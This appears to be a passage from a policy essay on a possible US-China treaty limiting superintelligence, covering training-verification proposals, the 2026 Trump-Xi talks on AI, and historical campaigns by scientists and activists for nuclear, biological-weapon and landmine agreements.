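In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how a developer trained a model. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the code and data. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips and repeat a small part of the training. If the result matched the stored fingerprint, the developer's record would be credible. The method works only on chips that inspectors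 know about, and it depends on hardware that the owner cannot tamper with. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not built a back door into that hardware.

So a treaty could begin with declared sites, chip counts and visits, and add checks on the training itself as governments came to trust the equipment. The remaining gaps in verification, including research, rule out only the strictest version of a treaty, which somewhat weakens the sceptic's case. A convinced president could also pay for better verification before negotiations began.

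### Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi's three meetings between May and November 2026 are a real test of the argument. Before the first, in Beijing in mid-May, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI published its open letter asking Trump to lead a treaty. The two governments discussed working together on safety standards but signed nothing on AI, and the American trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as a set of "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry.

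China's government described the result more favorably. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports that in July a foreign ministry spokesman offered to help carry out the "important consensus" that the two leaders had reached on AI. He did not say what the consensus was, and if there was one, neither side had set terms that the other could violate.

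After the summer's break-ins, many more people made requests ahead of the Washington summit in late September. On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump. They wanted common rules for testing advanced systems and asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes their aim as a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards. The signers were about a quarter of the 67 senators a treaty would need, and none was a Republican.

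The executives' requests were less ambitious. Amodei had called for coordination with authoritarian states as the last step of his plan. In the week of the summit, OpenAI asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threat warnings, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports. Altman, Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg attended the state dinner for Xi.

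The summit produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' written statements, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". These results are firmer than anything from Beijing because both governments put them in writing, but neither statement limits what a company or a government may build. Berkowitz points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

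The Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* concluded that calls for a meaningful framework on AI "fell on deaf ears". This is fair if "framework" means a set of rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts viewed the summit as a whole more favorably, arguing that its working groups could keep disputes from getting worse. The dialogue was also not entirely new, since American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

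The dates make it doubtful that the senators or OpenAI deserve credit for the incident channel. Bessent had suggested an alert mechanism after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, three days before the senators wrote. Enikos' *Politico*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, calls his proposal much narrower than theirs and notes that Trump had rejected a global body to govern AI in his speech to the UN on 22 September. The senators asked for a slowdown a day after the president had publicly refused one. The two governments then agreed on what the Treasury was already working on.

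### Shenzhen and the G20

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would help with a later treaty, because inspectors from both countries would have to agree on how to measure what a model can do.

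Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi again asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

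The next day, Bessent told CNBC in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. The Straits Times' report of the interview mentions no exchange of testing methods. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding.

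An unwritten understanding is worth much less than a written one, because the two sides may remember it differently and a later president could deny that it existed. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of military action, but is vaguer about what each side must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supports the principle, but thinks both countries still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

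The understanding also does not cover AI development. Both countries could fully comply with it and still build superintelligence, as long as a person approved each major military operation. The understanding would also be hard to verify, since one country cannot watch another's commanders make decisions.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who suggested that the two governments would start with something easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. On that view, the small steps of 2026 could lead to larger ones. Washington's new chip restrictions, issued three days before the meeting, make that less likely. Bessent's and Rubio's departments helped draft them, so the man who negotiated the AI dialogue also worked on the measure that angered China most.

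The fourth meeting had not happened by early December. The Miami summit was set for 14 and 15 December, with another private meeting between Trump and Xi likely on the sidelines, according to Enikos' *G20*. The United States had cut back the summit's formal agenda by July, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. Any progress on AI was therefore more likely to come from the private meeting than from the G20 itself.

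### How beliefs change interests

The 2026 talks confirm that the conditions for a treaty were missing. Trump was never convinced, so the talks can't show whether a convinced leader could have created those conditions. Their failure is consistent with both the sceptic's argument and the campaigners' view that the president was the main obstacle.

Campaigners can reply that a national interest depends partly on what leaders believe. Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 10, a catastrophe at −1,000, and a working treaty at 0. If racing leads to catastrophe with probability p, its expected value is 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 10 − 1,010p, so racing beats the treaty only when p is below about 1%. A leader who puts the risk at 0.1% values racing at about 9 and will refuse the treaty. One who puts it at 5% values racing at about −40 and will want the treaty badly, even though both leaders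 have the same goals. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the treaty removes the danger, which a leader may doubt even if he believes the risk is real.

A convinced leader can also act before any treaty exists, as Mikhail Gorbachev did when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985. A president could fund research on verification, offer talks on a narrow limit, or lobby senators of his own party, who may listen to him more than to scientists. None of this guarantees an agreement, but these steps show that one leader's beliefs can have effects beyond the leader.

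Bessent's case gives some support to this reply. He was already worried about the banks, and he made the incident channel a priority in his meetings with Chinese officials. One official's view of the danger may have changed what the United States asked for. But the channel did not require either country to give up any of its position in the race. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

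The sceptic can reasonably reply that leaders may choose beliefs that suit their interests, and a president who thinks his country is far ahead has a strong incentive to think the race is safe. Even sincere belief in the danger may not be enough, as the heads of the AI companies have shown. Each leader would also need some assurance about the other at about the same time.

### Starting with middle powers

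Campaigners who see little hope of persuading Washington or Beijing could begin with countries such as Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Their leaders are easier to reach, and some have a simpler route to ratification. A British government can ratify a treaty 21 sitting days after laying it before Parliament unless either house objects, and only the Commons can keep blocking it. Persuading a British prime minister with a majority therefore brings a campaign much closer to ratification than persuading an American president does.

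These countries also control parts of the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best products. If their governments acted together, they could slow the growth of computing power in both the United States and China. Miotti's proposed treaty relies on similar pressure against countries that don't join.

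The coalition's weak point is that its members do not train most of the models they worry about. Banning superintelligence only at home would hardly slow the race. If they withheld chipmaking machines or chips, the United States could answer with tariffs or threaten to withdraw military protection, which would frighten Taiwan and South Korea most. ASML's machines also contain American components, so Washington has some control over where they go. Chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep running in any case.

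States have concluded treaties without the major powers, including the ban on landmines, but middle powers have been slow to accept binding rules on AI. Even the Council of Europe's convention, which requires far less of them than a ban on superintelligence would, had not come into force after two years. Burnham's plan for a Manchester Compact at the 2027 G20 may move faster because he has not asked for a binding treaty. But the G20 decides by consensus, and both the United States and China are members, so he will still need Trump and Xi to agree.

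## Scientists who lobbied leaders over nuclear and biological weapons

Private citizens have tried before to persuade the leaders of rival powers to reach an agreement. Between 1944 and 1987, several scientists, a magazine editor and two heart doctors took proposals for controlling nuclear or biological weapons to the American, British and Soviet governments. Many of the letters and memos are now public, so historians can check some of the persuaders' claims. Nobody can yet check the claims of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI about its "working channels" in this way.

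### Niels Bohr and the Hyde Park memorandum

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned in England how far the Allies had got with the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built it, described Bohr's response in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in 1964. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to collapse after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt to raise the problem privately with Stalin before the bomb was ready. The Allies would offer scientific and industrial cooperation, and in return no country would keep secret any work that could threaten the others. Bohr called this an "open world".

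Bohr had better access than almost any AI campaigner has today. Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of atomic work, took up his case in London. In Washington, the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and returned with an encouraging message for the British.

Bohr's meeting with Churchill in the spring of 1944 went badly. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had not prepared him for it. Churchill and Cherwell bickered, and Bohr could hardly get a word in. On 22 May Bohr followed up with a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), reporting on the atomic bomb project and warning of its effects on relations between states. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

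Bohr met Roosevelt in late August 1944, and Oppenheimer remembered that their long talk left Bohr enormously encouraged. Three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In it, they rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control, and asked for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

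Bohr wanted a confidential approach to one man, with any public announcement to come later. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science and whom Roosevelt called in on 22 September, also misunderstood the idea. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) took Bohr to favour immediate disclosure, using the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by the British and Americans. That is close to the opposite of Bohr's plan, even though Bush was sympathetic and wanted to avoid a bad relationship with Russia himself.

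In the same memo, Roosevelt remembered the August meeting differently, saying he had seen Bohr briefly and listened. He was worried about security, and wanted to know whether Bohr could be trusted and how Frankfurter had found out about a secret project. Bush and Cherwell vouched for Bohr, and the next day Bush and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, agreed that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). By then, the suspicion had already ended Bohr's contact with the president. Bohr also wanted to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but never managed to.

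Some of this was bad luck, but much of it came from how Bohr approached leaders. He worked through go-betweens, one of whom was not supposed to know about the bomb. He had also received a friendly letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza inviting him to Russia. He declined, but then sent Roosevelt a note suggesting that scientists who trusted one another across borders could help lay the groundwork. Roosevelt was guarding a military secret, and the suggestion may have sounded to him like a leak.

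Even if the meeting had gone better, Soviet policy might not have changed. Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan but knew of nothing about Stalin that gave any hope that it would work. Bohr's failure is therefore good evidence that a leader can listen kindly without agreeing, but much weaker evidence that the world missed a chance to avoid the arms race.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

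The scientists had much more influence after the war. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to chair a committee on international control of atomic energy. Acheson's committee appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, with Oppenheimer as their physicist. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the consultants followed Oppenheimer's lead and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on most of the dangerous work.

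The monopoly was meant to make cheating easier to spot. Inspectors would not have to work out whether a state's uranium plant was for peaceful purposes, because only the authority could run such plants and any national one would be a violation. MIRI's draft treaty requires large chip clusters to move into declared facilities for a similar reason.

Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes on 17 March. The same day, President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present American policy at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the plan but added penalties. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June.

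Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban nuclear weapons first and discuss ways of checking compliance afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States would not surrender its bombs without controls in place, and neither side changed its position in the next six months. On 31 December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it had failed by early 1947.

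Baruch's penalties made the plan easier to reject, but it would probably have failed without them. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a call for international inspection in November 1946, after one of his scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position looked weak without it. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either.

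Bohr had foreseen part of this in March 1945, when he warned that waiting until competitive preparations were advanced would make an offer look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, later condemned Baruch's proposal as a device to preserve the American monopoly. China's Global Times made much the same complaint about Amodei's call to slow AI down.

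Within months, a handful of scientists persuaded the most powerful country in the world to adopt their design as policy, but the plan failed because the other side wanted the weapon more than the agreement. This is an awkward precedent for the coalition named after the plan.

### Norman Cousins between Kennedy and Khrushchev

Conditions were better for the 1963 test ban. The public had feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had just frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were already negotiating, but the talks had stalled.

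Norman Cousins edited the well-known American magazine *Saturday Review* and co-chaired SANE, a campaign against nuclear testing he had helped found. In late 1962, Pope John XXIII asked him to see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations with the Vatican. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Cousins went to President Kennedy before leaving and offered to carry a message. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and a test ban. Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev that December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter with proposals for a ban.

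A misunderstanding over inspections then almost ended the talks. Khrushchev believed the Americans would accept two to four visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt cheated. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963, and after six hours of conversation Khrushchev accepted there had been "an honest misunderstanding" and said the next move was Kennedy's.

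Back in Washington, Cousins suggested a speech offering the Russians an end to the Cold War. He sent in a 16-page draft, and Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, used parts of it in the address Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June. The historian Peter Kuznick says in American University's *Norman Cousins* that the CIA, the State Department and the military chiefs had no part in writing the speech. Negotiators agreed on a treaty in Moscow on 25 July. Cousins then helped run the public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

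Wittner gives Cousins a critical role. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, concludes that Cousins played only a small part in the larger effort, but at a pivotal moment. That seems right for the trips to Moscow, where he passed messages between two men who both wanted a treaty. His strongest claim to have changed what happened is the speech, which Kennedy aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote would never have been proposed by the State Department.

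Cousins also had a movement behind him. SANE and similar groups had spent six years turning people against testing, and Wittner thinks leading such a movement increased his influence. His success therefore does not show that private persuasion can replace mass campaigning.

The treaty required little of either military. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests, so the two countries did not have to resolve their dispute over inspections and could keep developing new weapons.

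### Soviet scientists and missile defence

Starting in 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences. These meetings were unofficial, or Track II, diplomacy, but some participants could brief their leaders when they got home.

In 1964 American scientists used such conversations to argue against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. They said a determined enemy could get past the defences and would respond by building more missiles, so both sides would spend a fortune without becoming safer. They proposed a treaty limiting ABM systems. Von Hippel reports in *Arms Control Physics* that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government to accept this view.

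In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still rejecting the argument against missile defences when the American defence secretary made it to him at a summit. The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, eight years after the conversations described by von Hippel, a physicist who later took part in similar exchanges. By then both governments had learned how expensive and unreliable the defences were. The scientists had predicted this, but each military could also see it for itself, and von Hippel claims only that the scientists contributed. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

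### The doctors, the physicist and Gorbachev

Soviet and American campaigners had their greatest influence on Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. They reached him through two Soviet insiders.

Time's *A new international campaign against nuclear war* describes the cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov as Soviet deputy health minister and an official physician to Leonid Brezhnev, then the country's leader. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown knew him through medicine. In his memoir, *Prescription for Survival*, Lown recalls a colleague urging him to write to Chazov about forming a joint medical organisation, because Chazov respected him and would listen. Lown had already sent a letter and received no answer. He kept trying, and in 1980 the two helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

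The other was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised the Communist Party on advanced weapons. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) write in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* that he had been friends with Gorbachev since their student days. Velikhov also chaired a committee of Soviet scientists that kept in touch with their American counterparts.

Lown had been arguing for a halt to nuclear tests as a simple step that one side could take first. On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev began a halt that was initially to last until the end of the year. He invited the United States to join, but President Reagan refused, saying that American scientists needed to do tests that the Soviets had already done (The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985)). Lown met Gorbachev that December and urged him to continue. Gorbachev extended the halt several times,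 and the Soviets did not test again until February 1987.

Extending the nuclear test moratorium did Gorbachev some political harm at home. An American government analysis held by the Reagan Library noted his unusual efforts to justify one extension to the Soviet public and concluded that he might face pressure to resume testing.

### The seismic stations

Reagan's officials also said nobody could verify a test ban. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought private scientists could answer this objection by placing seismometers near both countries' test sites. Nearby seismometers could pick up small explosions that might be mistaken for earthquakes from farther away.

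In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev asking for permission. He told Hughes (2026), in *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, that a journalist arranged lunch with a young Soviet diplomat, who insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the test moratorium. Adding that call would have made the project look like Soviet propaganda, and the diplomat's demand ended the attempt.

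The scientists offered a better route. In autumn 1985, at a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of Bohr's birth, Velikhov had told von Hippel that Moscow might let foreigners monitor its test site. In April 1986 von Hippel joined a group of parliamentarians visiting the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They exchanged polite statements, and von Hippel could not tell whether they had achieved anything. He suggested seeing Velikhov instead. Velikhov began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?", and they agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

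At the workshop Cochran presented his plan, and the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement to put three stations around each country's main test site. Velikhov told the Americans to come within about a month, long before a Soviet team could expect to visit the United States. Opposition was strong in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, but by July American seismologists were taking measurements in Kazakhstan, less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

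Von Hippel thinks this probably had more political effect than the moratorium itself, because it proved that the Soviet government would accept monitors on its soil. In August the US House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests, provided the Soviet moratorium continued. The proposal did not become law, and American testing went on until 1992. The Senate later rejected the comprehensive treaty that followed in 1996.

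Better evidence could not win over officials who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons for other reasons. In their history of later talks on verifying test limits, van der Vink and Paine say that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and treated them as a fatal flaw. Campaigners who solve the verification problem a government raises may find that its real objection was something else. The NRDC project was still useful because it gave members of Congress who wanted a ban an answer to the verification objection.

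### Why access mattered more in Moscow

The same scientists talked to both governments in the 1980s and had far more success with the Soviet one. Velikhov's committee argued that cheap countermeasures would defeat Reagan's planned space-based missile defence. By von Hippel's account, this barely affected the American debate directly. But it helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a rival system. In 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, argued publicly that Gorbachev should stop insisting on American restraint over space weapons as a condition for deep cuts in missiles. Von Hippel and colleagues believe that this helped change the Politburo's mind.

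The fullest explanation is in political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews. The book concludes that these networks at times played a crucial role because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Soviet leaders heard few independent views on military questions, so a trusted scientist with a different view could have a large effect. Once the leader agreed, officials carried out the decision, and no parliament or free press could obstruct it.

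In the United States, almost anyone could argue for a change, and a sympathetic congressman could hold a hearing. But weapons laboratories, the Pentagon, Congress and the president could each block the change.

In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) tested his theory against a change in the Soviet system after 1989. He found that disarmament campaigners became freer to speak but less effective at getting their policies carried out, because the leader could no longer simply order the rest of the state to follow.

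Soviet restraint may have had other causes. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, describes the popular American view that Reagan's military spending forced Gorbachev to give way. Economic weakness gave any Soviet leader reason to want a cheaper arms race, but it did not require him to stop nuclear tests unilaterally or let American scientists set up instruments in Kazakhstan. The scientists' networks are most convincing as an explanation of the particular steps Gorbachev took. Abrams gives them part of the credit for the test moratorium, and says the moratorium did not come from the defence or foreign ministries.

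If Evangelista is right, a campaign in China should look for a scientist whom the leadership already trusts with military secrets, as Soviet leaders trusted Velikhov. Foreigners gave Velikhov ideas and instruments, but they could not have taken his place. The United States is harder to classify at the moment. David Sacks stopped an executive order with a telephone call, which looks more like the Soviet system Evangelista described than the American one, but a treaty would still need the votes of 67 senators.

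### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

The clearest success is Richard Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the American programme in 1963 while consulting for the government's arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, he heard an officer recommend germ weapons because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought their low cost was the best reason not to develop them, because the United States could already afford nuclear weapons and a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mainly help poorer countries and terrorists.

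Meselson first helped organise a public petition to President Johnson in 1967. About 5,000 scientists signed it, but Johnson did not change the policy. In January 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew as a colleague at Harvard, became Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers arguing against biological weapons. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the whole programme that spring, and Kissinger ordered one.

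On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Three months later he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The decision was unilateral, so he didn't need foreign agreement or a Senate vote.

Meselson plausibly influenced the decision, because his argument about how cheap the weapons were appealed to American self-interest and he could put it directly to the man running the review. But Laird also wanted to end the programme, and the president's science advisers recommended giving up the weapons. A nerve gas accident that killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 had turned Congress against chemical and biological testing. Nixon was under attack over Vietnam and stood to gain from a popular gesture of peace. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the option of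 biological weapons, but the weapons were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used them. Without Meselson, Nixon might have made a similar decision later or kept part of the programme.

A treaty followed quickly because Britain had already drafted one. It had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968 and submitted a draft the next year. The Soviet Union at first insisted on covering chemical weapons too, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

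The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders took advantage of this and, within about two years of signing, set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of a civilian drugs industry. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some who worked in it later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

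In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson considered plausible for years. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet germ weapons programme had existed, Meselson led the investigation that traced the outbreak to the plant. Private persuasion had ended the American programme, but it gave no way to check what the Soviet one was doing. The United States could accept this uncertainty because its security had never depended on germ weapons.

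### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain their results. The ratings are judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

| Case | Access before the approach | Leaders' views beforehand | Proposal | Military cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Good, through a minister and a judge | Churchill hostile, Roosevelt unclear | A general aim | High | Rejected |
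| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Excellent in Washington, none in Moscow | Truman in favour, Stalin against | Detailed | Very high for both sides | No agreement |
| Cousins, 1962–63 | Good in Washington, an invitation in Moscow | Both in favour | Treaty already under negotiation | Low | Partial test ban |
| ABM systems, 1964–72 | Good on the Soviet side | Soviet leaders unconvinced at first | Outline of a treaty | Fairly low | Treaty, until 2002 |
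| Test moratorium and monitoring, 1985–87 | Excellent in Moscow | Gorbachev in favour, Reagan against | Detailed for monitoring | Moderate | Soviet pause of 18 months and foreign monitors |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Good, through Kissinger | Nixon receptive | Detailed, with a British draft treaty | Low | American renunciation, then a treaty the Soviet Union broke |

Everyone in the table had good access to at least one government, including those who failed, so access cannot explain why some succeeded. A ready proposal helped in 1963 and 1969, but the Baruch Plan failed despite being as detailed as the proposals that succeeded. The clearest difference between the failures and the successes is how much governments were asked to give up. Bohr and Baruch wanted them to share control of what looked like the decisive weapon of the age, while Cousins and Meselson asked them to give up something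 they could manage without.

The leaders' views follow a similar pattern. Leaders tend to like proposals that require them to give up little, so it is hard to tell whether their views or the small sacrifice explains the outcome. Gorbachev is the best evidence that a leader's own views matter separately, since he accepted a sacrifice that his ministries and much of the Politburo would have avoided. Even so, he only stopped nuclear testing for a year and a half and did not disarm.

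These cases suggest that modest requests for an AI treaty are more likely to succeed. Trump and Xi treat AI as a source of national power, so a ban on superintelligence is much closer to the failed proposals of 1944 and 1946 than to the successful ones of 1963 and 1969. Joint work on verification, or a limit on something neither military wants, would be closer to the successes. Campaigners who want more can take some encouragement from the ABM Treaty, because Soviet leaders changed their minds about the value of missile defence. If researchers could show that nobody can control superintelligence, a government might similarly come to see it as a weapon that doesn't work.

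These lessons all come from remembered cases, which are not a random sample. Cousins and Lown wrote memoirs, and von Hippel and Cochran took part in the events they describe. Bohr's failure is remembered because he was already famous. A lesser-known scientist who met a minister and changed nothing probably left no memoir and drew no attention from historians. Six famous cases therefore cannot show how often this kind of persuasion works. The pattern in the table could also mislead, because many well-drafted proposals that were easy to adopt may have reached receptive leaders and still failed, leaving no record.

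## Campaigns for bans on weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals

The scientists who campaigned on nuclear weapons mostly lobbied the governments that had them. Since the 1990s, campaigners against other weapons have usually started with the governments of smaller countries that already agreed with them, written a treaty together, and invited other countries to join. This method produced three bans in twenty years, but the United States, Russia and China joined none of them. All three countries joined the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer, which the largest manufacturer of the harmful chemicals had come to support.

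### Landmines

A child can set off an antipersonnel mine as easily as a soldier can, even decades after a war has ended. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). In one of the campaign's first successes, Bobby Muller, who ran the veterans' group, worked with Senator Patrick Leahy, whose bill that year halted American exports of the mines.

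The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already restricted landmines. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Campaigners asked for a complete ban when the members reviewed the rules in 1995 and 1996, but got only tighter limits.

Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. Most delegates expected it to end with a political declaration. Instead, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by inviting them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Officials in his ministry had suggested this, and he had not consulted Canada's allies, some of whom were furious.

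Axworthy's invitation gave campaigners a deadline and let them ask every government whether it would come to Ottawa and sign. Austria drafted a text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. The ICBL had a seat at the negotiations. In December, fourteen months after the invitation, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) records that the campaign and its founding coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

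Mass campaigning had made landmines an issue on which ministers wanted to be seen acting. The ICBL had grown to more than 1,000 organisations, and in January 1997 television viewers around the world saw Diana, Princess of Wales, walk through a minefield in Angola. But a treaty also needed a date, a venue and a draft, which a few persuaded officials in Canada, Austria and Norway supplied. If Axworthy had not made his offer, another government might have made a similar one, since Belgium had banned the mines at home in 1995. The resulting treaty would probably have taken longer and allowed more exceptions.

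Persuasion worked less well on the United States. President Clinton had called in 1994 for eventually eliminating landmines. In April 1996, fifteen retired American officers, including the Gulf War commander Norman Schwarzkopf, told him in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. But the serving military chiefs still wanted mines to defend South Korea. At the negotiations in Norway, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. Majority voting had made the treaty stricter, but it also meant that the other governments did not have to accommodate the United States. They refused, and Clinton did not sign.

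### What the landmine ban changed

According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the treaty now binds 162 states, and 94 of them have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states outside it, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. The campaigners do much of the checking themselves, through an annual report, the Landmine Monitor. They can do this because mines injure people in the open and governments declare their stocks. Outsiders could not check on AI training in this way.

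The treaty's first withdrawals came in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five countries are on or near the Russian border, and they cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). More than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern and at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but none of the five governments reversed its decision.

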